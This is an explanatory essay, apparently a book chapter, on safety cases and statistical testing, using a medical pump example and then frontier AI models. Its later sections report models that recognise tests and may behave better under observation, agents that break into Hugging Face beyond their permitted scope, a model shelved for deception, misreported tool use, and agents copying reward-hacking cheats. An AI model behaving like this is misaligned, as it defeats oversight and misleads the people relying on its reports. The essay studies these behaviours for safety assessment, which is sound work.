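Wilkinson replies to Leveson that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each case rigorously because they know about confirmation bias. A regulator with no stake in the pump's sales could insist on an answer about air bubbles. Wilkinson helped to develop the British offshore regime and designed the Australian regulator, and so is not neutral, but does know from experience how such reviews work.

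Independent review can still fail. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that the Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave also quotes evidence to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Reviewers therefore need expertise and time to question the argument, and the power to reject it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, citing research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

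There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Wilkinson quotes Leveson as saying that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that Leveson gives no source and that the published North Sea figures do not support the claim. But the figures Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules took effect, so they cannot show whether accident rates improved on those before the rules.

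Wilkinson's main positive evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the British rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing the safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but generally favourable, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Because the review covered perceived benefits, it is better evidence that companies found the work useful than that fewer people died.

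In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the method's value poor, even though all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. Most of the support they found came from interviews and accounts of individual projects. No company is likely to pay for the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without, to compare the results. Habli and colleagues add that most other safety methods also lack good evidence, so it is more useful to ask whether safety cases do more good than spending the same money on something else.

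Accident records could take centuries to show whether requiring safety cases reduces accidents. If an industry averaged one disaster every 20 years and a new rule halved that rate, researchers would need about 400 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. That assumes they knew the old rate exactly. Studies of intermediate results are more practical. Researchers could plant known hazards in a design and count how many of them different teams find with and without a safety case.

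### Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Since 2024, researchers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute is studying them. Its researchers have drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks.

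Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition, think that much of this work uses the name "safety case" but not the method. Most of the AI cases they reviewed focus on the decision to release a finished model, and base the claim that it is safe on tests that found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests of the finished engine are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues also object to a template that gives evidence for a claim of "no risk" of new kinds of cyberattack without an argument connecting the two.

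Their own example begins with the claim that a frontier model does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazards. The model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it might be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in tests while pursuing other aims. For each hazard, they set out controls during development, at release and afterwards. To reduce the weapons risk, a developer might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and then record who accepted the remaining risk.

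This is closer to the pump's safety case, but the pump's makers can trace a cut-off at a fixed flow to a few lines of code. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers of AI models discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and cannot fully trace its behaviour to its parts. A record of careful decisions may show that the developer took the hazard seriously, but showing that those decisions worked still depends largely on tests, which are weaker evidence for learned behaviour than for ordinary code.

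The sub-claim that the makers have missed no important hazard is also much harder to defend for such a model. The pump can do only a few things, so nurses and engineers have some hope of listing the ways it could hurt a patient. People use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never considered, and new prompts or further training can bring out new behaviour. Lee and colleagues therefore propose reopening the case whenever a new ability is discovered. This is sensible because nobody can complete the list of hazards, but the developer may learn of a hazard only after releasing the model.

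Lee and colleagues also offer a pattern for cases with no fixed standard of correct output. The developer compares the AI system with the process people used before and argues that it adds no unacceptable risk. Their case study is a system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. The argument depends on the old process having been acceptable, which nobody may ever have certified. The comparison also gives little help with dangers the old process could not cause, such as the same error in thousands of decisions at once.

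Developers already publish some of the material for a safety case in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models and describe risks, test results and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues also see an implicit risk argument in research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which reduced a measure of scheming, or covert misbehaviour, from over 10% to under 1%. To use that result in a safety case, the developer would have to say which situations the figure covers and why the remaining rate is tolerable. In a million similar situations, a rate just below 1% would mean almost 10,000 incidents.

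Setting a tolerable level of risk is especially hard for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction might seem to outweigh everything else in a risk calculation, and suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to ease this problem. But if the harm counts as infinite, no cost of preventing it is grossly disproportionate. Someone would still have to choose a finite value for the harm or a maximum probability for it.

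*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), by specialists who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, warns that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques or fail to explain its claims to the public. Some AI researchers doubt the method itself. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence. This objection is close to Leveson's, and a countercase written by people outside the company would partly answer it.

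The duty to produce such an argument varies by industry. British law has required safety cases for offshore installations since 1992, and Loba and colleagues report that international rules require a safety argument before an automated vehicle can receive type approval. In early 2026, Feakins and colleagues wrote that developers of frontier models worked under voluntary commitments, without the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Each developer set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities.

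Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties examine each AI safety case before approval. They also propose a public registry of approved versions, so that auditors can trace later changes. An examiner could check the pump's evidence against a limit of one harmful overdose per 10 million hours, but for a frontier model would first need an agreed list of harms and a limit for each.

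## Why learned behaviour is harder to test

Suppose the pump's makers want it to adjust a painkiller dose to the patient's breathing and pulse, as an experienced nurse would, rather than only hold a set rate. Nobody can write down exactly how nurses do this, so the makers train a neural network on records from wards where nurses adjusted the dose by hand. The network replaces the written rule that set the motor speed.

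### What the makers give up with the written rule

The old controller had to keep the flow within 5% of the set rate, and a tester could check that with a measuring jug. The makers can still state some limits for the learned controller, such as a maximum hourly dose, and prove that a few lines of ordinary code enforce them. Within those limits, they can specify the right dose only through examples. Two doctors may disagree about the right dose for the same patient, so the tester has no reliable oracle for judging whether the controller chose correctly.

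The makers also lose the shortcuts that came from reading the code. An engineer could see that the old controller used pressure and volume only to stop the motor, which cut the search from 2⁶⁴ cases to 2³². A network multiplies every reading by learned numbers and mixes the results in each layer, so the engineer cannot safely ignore any reading. Code coverage becomes almost meaningless, because the program that runs a network is a short set of loops and a single test executes nearly all of it. Testers also cannot rely on the finding that no recorded failure needed more than six factors, because it came from conventional programs, where few decisions depend on many variables. A network's output can depend on all its inputs.

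Learned behaviour can also change abruptly between similar inputs. Ordinary software can do this too, but a tester who reads the code can find the places where it happens, such as the limit at 327.67 millilitres an hour. A network may give very different doses to two nearly identical patients, and nobody chose the point where the dose changes or knows where it is. Language models can be just as sensitive to small changes in a request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure how much such changes alter the chance of a harmful answer.

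The clean-run formula uses only the hours and the failures, so thirty million hours without an overdose support the same claim for a network as for written code. The flow limiter also works as before. But the makers used to rely on several kinds of evidence, and now they have to rely mostly on statistics, which depend on the test conditions matching those on the wards.

### Open-ended inputs and answers that vary

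A language model accepts almost any text. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of possible 100-token messages has 470 digits, compared with 193 for one second of the pump's readings. Most of those messages are gibberish, but nobody can list the ones that make sense.

An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, also responds to what those tools return. A single run of a coding agent can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of the code it is working on, network responses and temporary faults, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A tester has to recreate all of these to repeat the run.

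Even an identical request can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time, because developers usually have a language model pick each token at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. If the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 1,000, a tester who tries the request once will almost certainly record a pass. If a thousand users each send it once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets the harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the total risk can be high even when every individual request is unlikely to produce a harmful answer.

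### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Suppose the new pump doses every patient well except premature babies below a certain weight, whom it always overdoses, and that these babies make up one in a million of the makers' test cases. The chance that 100,000 randomly drawn tests include even one of them is

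1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

The makers would probably see a perfect record. If real use matched the tests, the pump would harm one patient in a million, which might be tolerable as an average. But in a unit for premature babies, perhaps one patient in ten is below that weight, and the pump would harm every one of those babies.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives two examples of conditions that are rare in tests but common for some users. A self-driving car's tests may include very little snow, while an owner in a snowy region drives in it on nearly every trip. A language model's test set may contain few abusive messages, although some users write that way most of the time.

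If the makers know about such a group, they can add more of its members to the tests. In the earlier example of children's wards, they could at least work out how much weaker their evidence was for children, because they knew how many hours the pumps had spent in those wards. They cannot work this out for a condition nobody has thought to record.

### A limit for testers who only sample

Srivastava has turned this problem into a theorem. It concerns a tester who draws inputs at random from a test distribution and sees only the outputs. The tester wants to estimate a model's average harm in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1, but has no samples of real use. The model might be either of two candidates. They behave identically except under some condition, where one of them is more harmful. Whatever method the tester uses, for at least one of the two candidates the expected error of the estimate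 is at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

Here *m* is the number of tests, and ε is the largest share of test inputs that could meet the condition. δ is the smallest share of real inputs that meet it, and is greater than ε. *L* is how much more harm the dangerous candidate does, on average, on inputs that meet the condition than on other inputs.

The last factor, (1 − ε)^*m*, is the chance that no test meets the condition when the condition's share is exactly ε. If no test meets it, the tester sees the same results from both candidates. Their true levels of harm differ by at least δ*L*, so any single estimate is off by at least δ*L*/2 for one of them. The formula has a quarter instead of a half because the proof counts only the times when the estimate is closer to the wrong candidate.

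For the pump in the unit for premature babies, ε is one in a million and δ is one in ten. If an overdose counts as a harm of 1 and a correct dose as 0, *L* is 1.

| Number of tests | Chance of meeting the condition | Least expected error in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.9 |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.12 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0.0001 |

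The true risk in that unit is either zero or ten percentage points, so an error of 2.3 points is large. The error falls almost to zero once the tests are likely to include such a baby. The theorem generously assumes that the two candidates' outputs never overlap when the condition arises, so a single encounter is enough to show which one is dangerous.

None of this shows that any given model is unsafe. The theorem assumes that a dangerous twin exists and shows how hard it would be to distinguish from the safe one. It does not give the probability that training would produce such a twin, and Srivastava says that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The limit also applies only if testers draw their cases from the test distribution. If the makers suspect that low weight matters and make it one test case in a thousand, 100,000 tests will include about a hundred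 low-weight babies. The theorem therefore matters mainly for conditions that nobody suspects.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

Testers can learn more from each test by recording how close it came to failing. Jones and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, measured how likely each request was to get a harmful answer, instead of whether it got one on a single try. They could often calculate this likelihood from the model's token probabilities. It is tiny for most requests, and much of the risk comes from the few most likely to get a harmful answer. A larger set of requests will usually include some that are even more likely to get one.

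Their method predicts how much worse. It converts each request's probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Let *S* be the share of requests with a higher score than ψ. For the highest scores, the logarithm of *S* is often close to a straight line:

log *S* ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The testers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores, then extend the line. To predict the worst of *n* requests, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for ψ. If the line is straight, log *p* shrinks by the same proportion for every tenfold increase in the number of requests, 30% in this invented example.

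| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 22,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 134 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 31 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 11 | forecast |

A tester who sent each of the first thousand requests once would probably see no harmful answers, yet the results already indicate that some are likely at a larger scale.

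To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecast was too low, which gives false reassurance, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

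Most of these trials measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many ways. In a smaller trial, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request and looked for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the worst request were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The method also worked well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but the researchers warned that a model's choices there might not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

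All these trials drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, so they did not test the effect of distribution shift. The largest jump in the number of requests was about a thousandfold, while real services handle billions of requests.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. They scored each message by the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

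They attribute such errors partly to chance and partly to the model. The line may bend beyond the tested range, or the small test set may lack a rare kind of input that produces the worst behaviour. No forecaster can fill that gap if the common inputs carry little information about the rare ones. The premature babies posed the same problem, but here both sets of inputs come from the same source.

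Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model to make its worst results easier to forecast. During training they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small part and a large part, use the small part to forecast the worst results in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In two artificial settings this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic messages the median reduction in squared error was a factor of 3.3, which nearly halves the error itself. Developers would still need a training set that contains the rare kinds of input, or inputs similar enough to them.

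### Searching for failures and looking inside

Testers can look for bad inputs instead of waiting for them to turn up. In an *adversarial search*, people or programs keep changing a request to make a harmful answer more likely. This is a form of the debug testing described earlier, so finding a failure does not show how often users will meet it. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can turn up behaviour too rare to matter. It can also miss common behaviour by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck before it reaches the worst case.

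Forecasts can make a search more efficient. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, a cheap one and a better but more expensive one. They picked the more effective option 63% of the time, or 79% when the difference was large. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time.

Looking inside a model can help testers estimate how often it gives harmful answers, instead of only searching for examples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method that adjusts the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers much more often. Testers sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in five, and the original is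 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then one in 10,000. The method estimated rates of about that size from just 500 samples, whereas a tester sampling the original directly would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

This gives the rate for one request at a time. To get a rate for a whole service, testers still need to know which requests people will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) provoked severe overuse of computing resources in 12 models and estimated how often it would occur. The estimates varied widely with both the model and the mix of prompts.

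Srivastava also considers a *probe*, a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags the dangerous condition. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous cases and correctly clears 90% of the others. By Srivastava's formula, about 1.5 million samples of real use and the same number of test samples would be enough to estimate the average harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. That figure is cautious, but it shows that a tester with a probe still needs data from real use. With such data and a reliable judge of the outputs, the tester could reach the same precision by checking about 18,000 outputs directly. A probe is more useful where the harm is hard to see in the output.

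### Replaying real conversations

If the main difficulty is reproducing the mix of inputs, developers can use inputs from a model already in service. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After release, the company runs the same checks on real traffic to see whether its predictions were right.

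The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. For earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. OpenAI reports that the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

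When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change. For banned content, it was right 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance, though they are mainly meant to put a model under stress.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates did not. It is still useful, because a developer most needs a warning when a rate is about to change.

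The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute the error more to the simulated environment than to any change in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The Ariane 5 engineers had a similar problem when they used software models in place of the rocket's real navigation units.

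These comparisons also depend on the checking model, which judged both the simulated and the real replies. Any kind of misbehaviour that it always fails to detect would go uncounted in both, and the prediction would look accurate.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate would still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages, so the company continues to use adversarial tests and to search for severe but rare failures. It also warns that people may use a more capable model differently, so past conversations may not represent future ones.

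### When a model can tell that it is being tested

An ordinary pump controller cannot tell a test bench from a hospital ward, but some current AI models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Their written reasoning may mention that a task looks like a test, or discuss what an evaluator would want to see. In an article on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its 2026 system card, the news site Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of samples when the model was set to reason at length.

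The clean-run formula holds only if each trial has the same chance of failing in the test as in use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, that condition is not met, and the results describe only its behaviour under observation. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, but it recognised 41% of them and would have passed those regardless. Only about 5,900 tests then count, and the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% classical confidence, rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000.

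That loss may be more than modest, because the recognised tests may well not be a random selection. A tester has to invent the situations that would be most dangerous in reality, and invented situations are often the easiest to recognise. In the worst case, the model recognises every test and is dangerous only outside them. The condition in Srivastava's formula is then "this is not a test", so ε is 0 and δ is 1, and the least expected error is *L*/4, however many tests the developer runs.

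A model might note that a task looks artificial and then do exactly what it would have done anyway, so signs of recognition do not prove that its behaviour changed. But the developer needs evidence that it did not change, and the usual pass rate does not provide it.

Replayed conversations reduce the problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were from real use or from a test, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For traditional test sets, made up mostly of artificial examples, the figure was almost 100%. Replaying conversations helps least with the rarest and most dangerous situations, because there may be no real conversations of that kind to replay.

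Tests of agents also need convincing simulated tools. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents and had another model simulate the tools' replies. At first, a model acting as judge could easily tell the simulated runs from real ones. After the researchers gave the simulating model more information, such as the code as it stood at the time, the judge did little better than chance.

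### Testing at scale, and a model that failed

Software models are easier to test than cars and pumps in one important way, because developers can run thousands of copies at once. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks from its own staff. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a particular kind of failure never occurs in a run of that size, and the tasks match real use, testers can claim with 95% classical confidence that its rate is below 1 in 18,000 tasks.

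Developers can also give two models exactly the same conversation and compare the replies. This makes it much easier to tell whether a new model is worse than the old one, even if nobody knows either model's true failure rate. Waymo cannot send a human driver and its own car through the same minute of traffic to compare them.

Developers can turn one model's failure into a test for later models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the company's products, went beyond the permitted target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. How strongly the GPT-6 Astra result supports a low failure rate depends on the number of trials. No failures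 in 100 trials would support only the claim that the rate is below 3% in situations like those in the test. The break-in also shows that testing a capable agent can itself do harm.

Test results led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of keeping to its authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions.

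A failure found in testing is easier to interpret than a clean record because it does not depend on the same assumptions. If a model deceives its testers, they know that it can deceive, whatever mix of inputs they used. If it had recognised the test, it would probably have behaved better. But these problems were common enough for two models' scores to differ. A deception that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

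## When the system changes after it was tested

Developers usually respond to a failed test by changing the system. The pump's makers might correct a line of code or retrain the network, but their old test results then come from a pump they will no longer sell. How far those results apply to the new pump depends on what changed. Discarding them all is wasteful if the two pumps are nearly the same, but keeping them all assumes that the change did no harm.

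| Kind of change | Example | What the old tests still describe |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | The makers correct one line of the controller | Everything the fix cannot affect, if engineers can show what that is |
| Retraining | The makers train the network again on new ward records | The motor, limiter and alarm, but not the network's choices |
| Learning during use | Each pump adjusts itself to its own ward | The pump as it was on the day of the test |
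| New setting | The same pump moves to a children's ward | Situations that occur on both wards |
| New memory, tools or fellow agents | An AI agent that sets doses starts reading other agents' notes | The agent working alone |

Retraining usually alters almost all of a network's learned numbers at once, so engineers cannot identify any behaviour that must have stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues treat thorough retraining, like a move to another country, as a change that gives the system a new and unknown failure rate. A new network also makes different mistakes for the safety layers to catch. The makers might still argue that the flow limiter is unchanged and will catch them, but Zhao and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning only as a first approximation. For example, the old network's worst mistakes may have been sudden jumps in speed, which the limiter stops. If the new network tends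 to run slightly fast for hours, below the limiter's maximum, the limiter's 300 successful trips are no evidence that it will help.

Learning during use also reduces the evidence available for each version of the software. A thousand identical pumps can pool 30 million hours without an overdose. If each has adjusted itself to its own ward, there are a thousand different programs with 30,000 hours each. At 95% classical confidence, 30,000 hours supports a limit of only one overdose per 10,000 hours for any one pump, and even those hours were recorded on earlier states of its program. The makers could avoid this by freezing the software on the wards, collecting the pumps' records and releasing an occasional update that they can test like any other.

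A new setting can undermine old evidence even if the code stays the same. Waymo's good injury record, for instance, came from ordinary streets. In November 2026 California barred its cars from state freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Officials said three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over closed lanes and police hand signals.

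### The same model among other agents

An AI agent may behave differently even when nobody has changed the model or the task, because its actions also depend on the notes it has kept, the results its tools return and what other agents have written. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads between them.

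Each agent had to solve a programming problem whose test wrongly rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, but an agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer who accurately tested the model alone could therefore have badly underestimated how often agents would cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

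Some agents cheated before they had seen another agent cheat. Vaid traced this to a single line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone had the same line in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated.

Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. Seeing a cheat could also affect later work. On a second problem with an empty file, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% if their first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, so most of the carry-over depended on keeping the full conversation.

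Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its neighbours' code but no label showing whether the system had accepted it. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. The percentages may also be very different in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Vaid advises letting models see other agents' graded work during evaluations, which would at least bring testing closer to how people now use the models.

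### Why a repair can make things worse

Engineers often make machines highly reliable in small steps. They find the part that breaks most often, strengthen it, test the new part on its own and leave the rest unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works if the machine's reliability depends in a simple way on the reliability of its parts, so that improving a part improves the machine. The method can fail even in machinery, because strengthening one part may shift the strain to another that cannot bear it.

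A small edit can affect distant parts of a program, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two versions are. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems stop improving after a long series of repairs, because each new repair is as likely to do harm as good. They still favour small changes, provided designers keep the interactions between parts simple, for example by putting functions on separate hardware.

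A run of harmless updates is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and an observer who started out knowing nothing about it. The observer should give the next attempt a probability of success of

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After ten safe updates to the pump's software, the formula gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the eleventh will be safe. Reaching 99% would take 98 safe updates in a row. The formula also assumes that all the updates are alike, but the next one may be the first to change the dose calculation.

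A software update in August 2025 led some Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses to drive on too early, according to the account Waymo gave the US road safety regulator in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Combined with that change, the feature caused some stopped cars to calculate that they were in the bus's way and drive on.

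Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In a letter dated 5 November, it reassured the Austin school district about software updates. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district counted five more violations after that letter. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix.

On 12 January 2026, well after the installation, another car passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

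NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the known violations occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry had only just begun, and Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Both sides could be partly right if, as the January incident suggests, the update removed the fault it targeted but other weaknesses, including human ones, still led to the same violation.

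### What re-running the old tests shows

After a change, developers normally rerun their old tests. This takes little effort, and it catches a repair that breaks something the tests cover. But before the old version went on sale, the developers had already repaired it until it passed those same tests. A new fault may well be in something the tests do not cover.

Old recordings of real use can be more valuable than old test cases. Suppose the makers have 300,000 hours of readings from hospital wards. If they run the new controller on these readings and it makes no errors, the result counts as fresh evidence about the new version, provided two conditions hold. First, the makers must not have used the recordings to design or train the controller, or they may have fitted it to that particular test. Second, the readings must not depend on what the controller does. If the new version ran the motor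 faster, a real patient's breathing would change, but the recording would still show the response to the old dose.

The makers can also give both versions the same inputs and examine only the cases where the outputs differ. They then have far fewer outputs to judge, though they still need to run almost as many tests. If the versions agree on a billion randomly chosen sets of readings, the makers can claim with 95% classical confidence that the versions differ on fewer than three sets in a billion. At 36,000 sets an hour, that limit still allows a difference as often as about once every 9,300 hours.

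After a bug fix, reading the code may let engineers keep more of the old evidence. If they can prove that the new line affects the motor speed only when the bag is nearly empty, the old evidence remains valid for fuller bags. This doesn't work for a retrained network, because all its outputs may have shifted slightly.

### When the new version is probably no worse

Often the makers cannot prove that a change leaves behaviour intact, but have good reasons to think the new version is no worse than the old one. Many industries already use this idea. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, mention the transport principle that a new system should be "globally at least equivalent" and the American test of "substantial equivalence" for medical devices. They argue that assessors often either count the old evidence in full or ignore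 it, and that neither makes sense when they are unsure that the new version is no worse.

Suppose tests of the old pump gave a 95% Bayesian probability that it met its target, and the makers are 90% sure that the new version is no worse. If the old pump met its target and the new version is no worse, the new version meets the target too. In the worst case the two doubts add up to 15%, so the makers can claim at least 85% confidence in the new version. If further tests of the old pump had raised its probability to 99%, they could claim 89%. But no amount of testing the old pump would let them claim more than 90% on this basis, because those tests cannot show whether the change did harm.

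Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues work through a more detailed example, using conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. A self-driving car has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer with the same software. For each season, the assessor starts 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, because 9% of summer scenarios are difficult, compared with 14% of winter ones. The assessor needs to support a weaker claim, that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

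With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the reported confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it only to about 0.899. An estimated 120 more summer scenarios would have raised it by the same amount.

The gain levels off because winter driving can remove only part of the doubt. The car might be unsafe in both seasons, and every clean winter scenario makes this less likely. It might also drive well in winter but badly in summer, perhaps because more children play in the street, and a perfect winter record is consistent with that. The assessor has allowed a 10% chance that summer is worse, and the method assumes the least favourable version of this, which only summer driving can make less likely.

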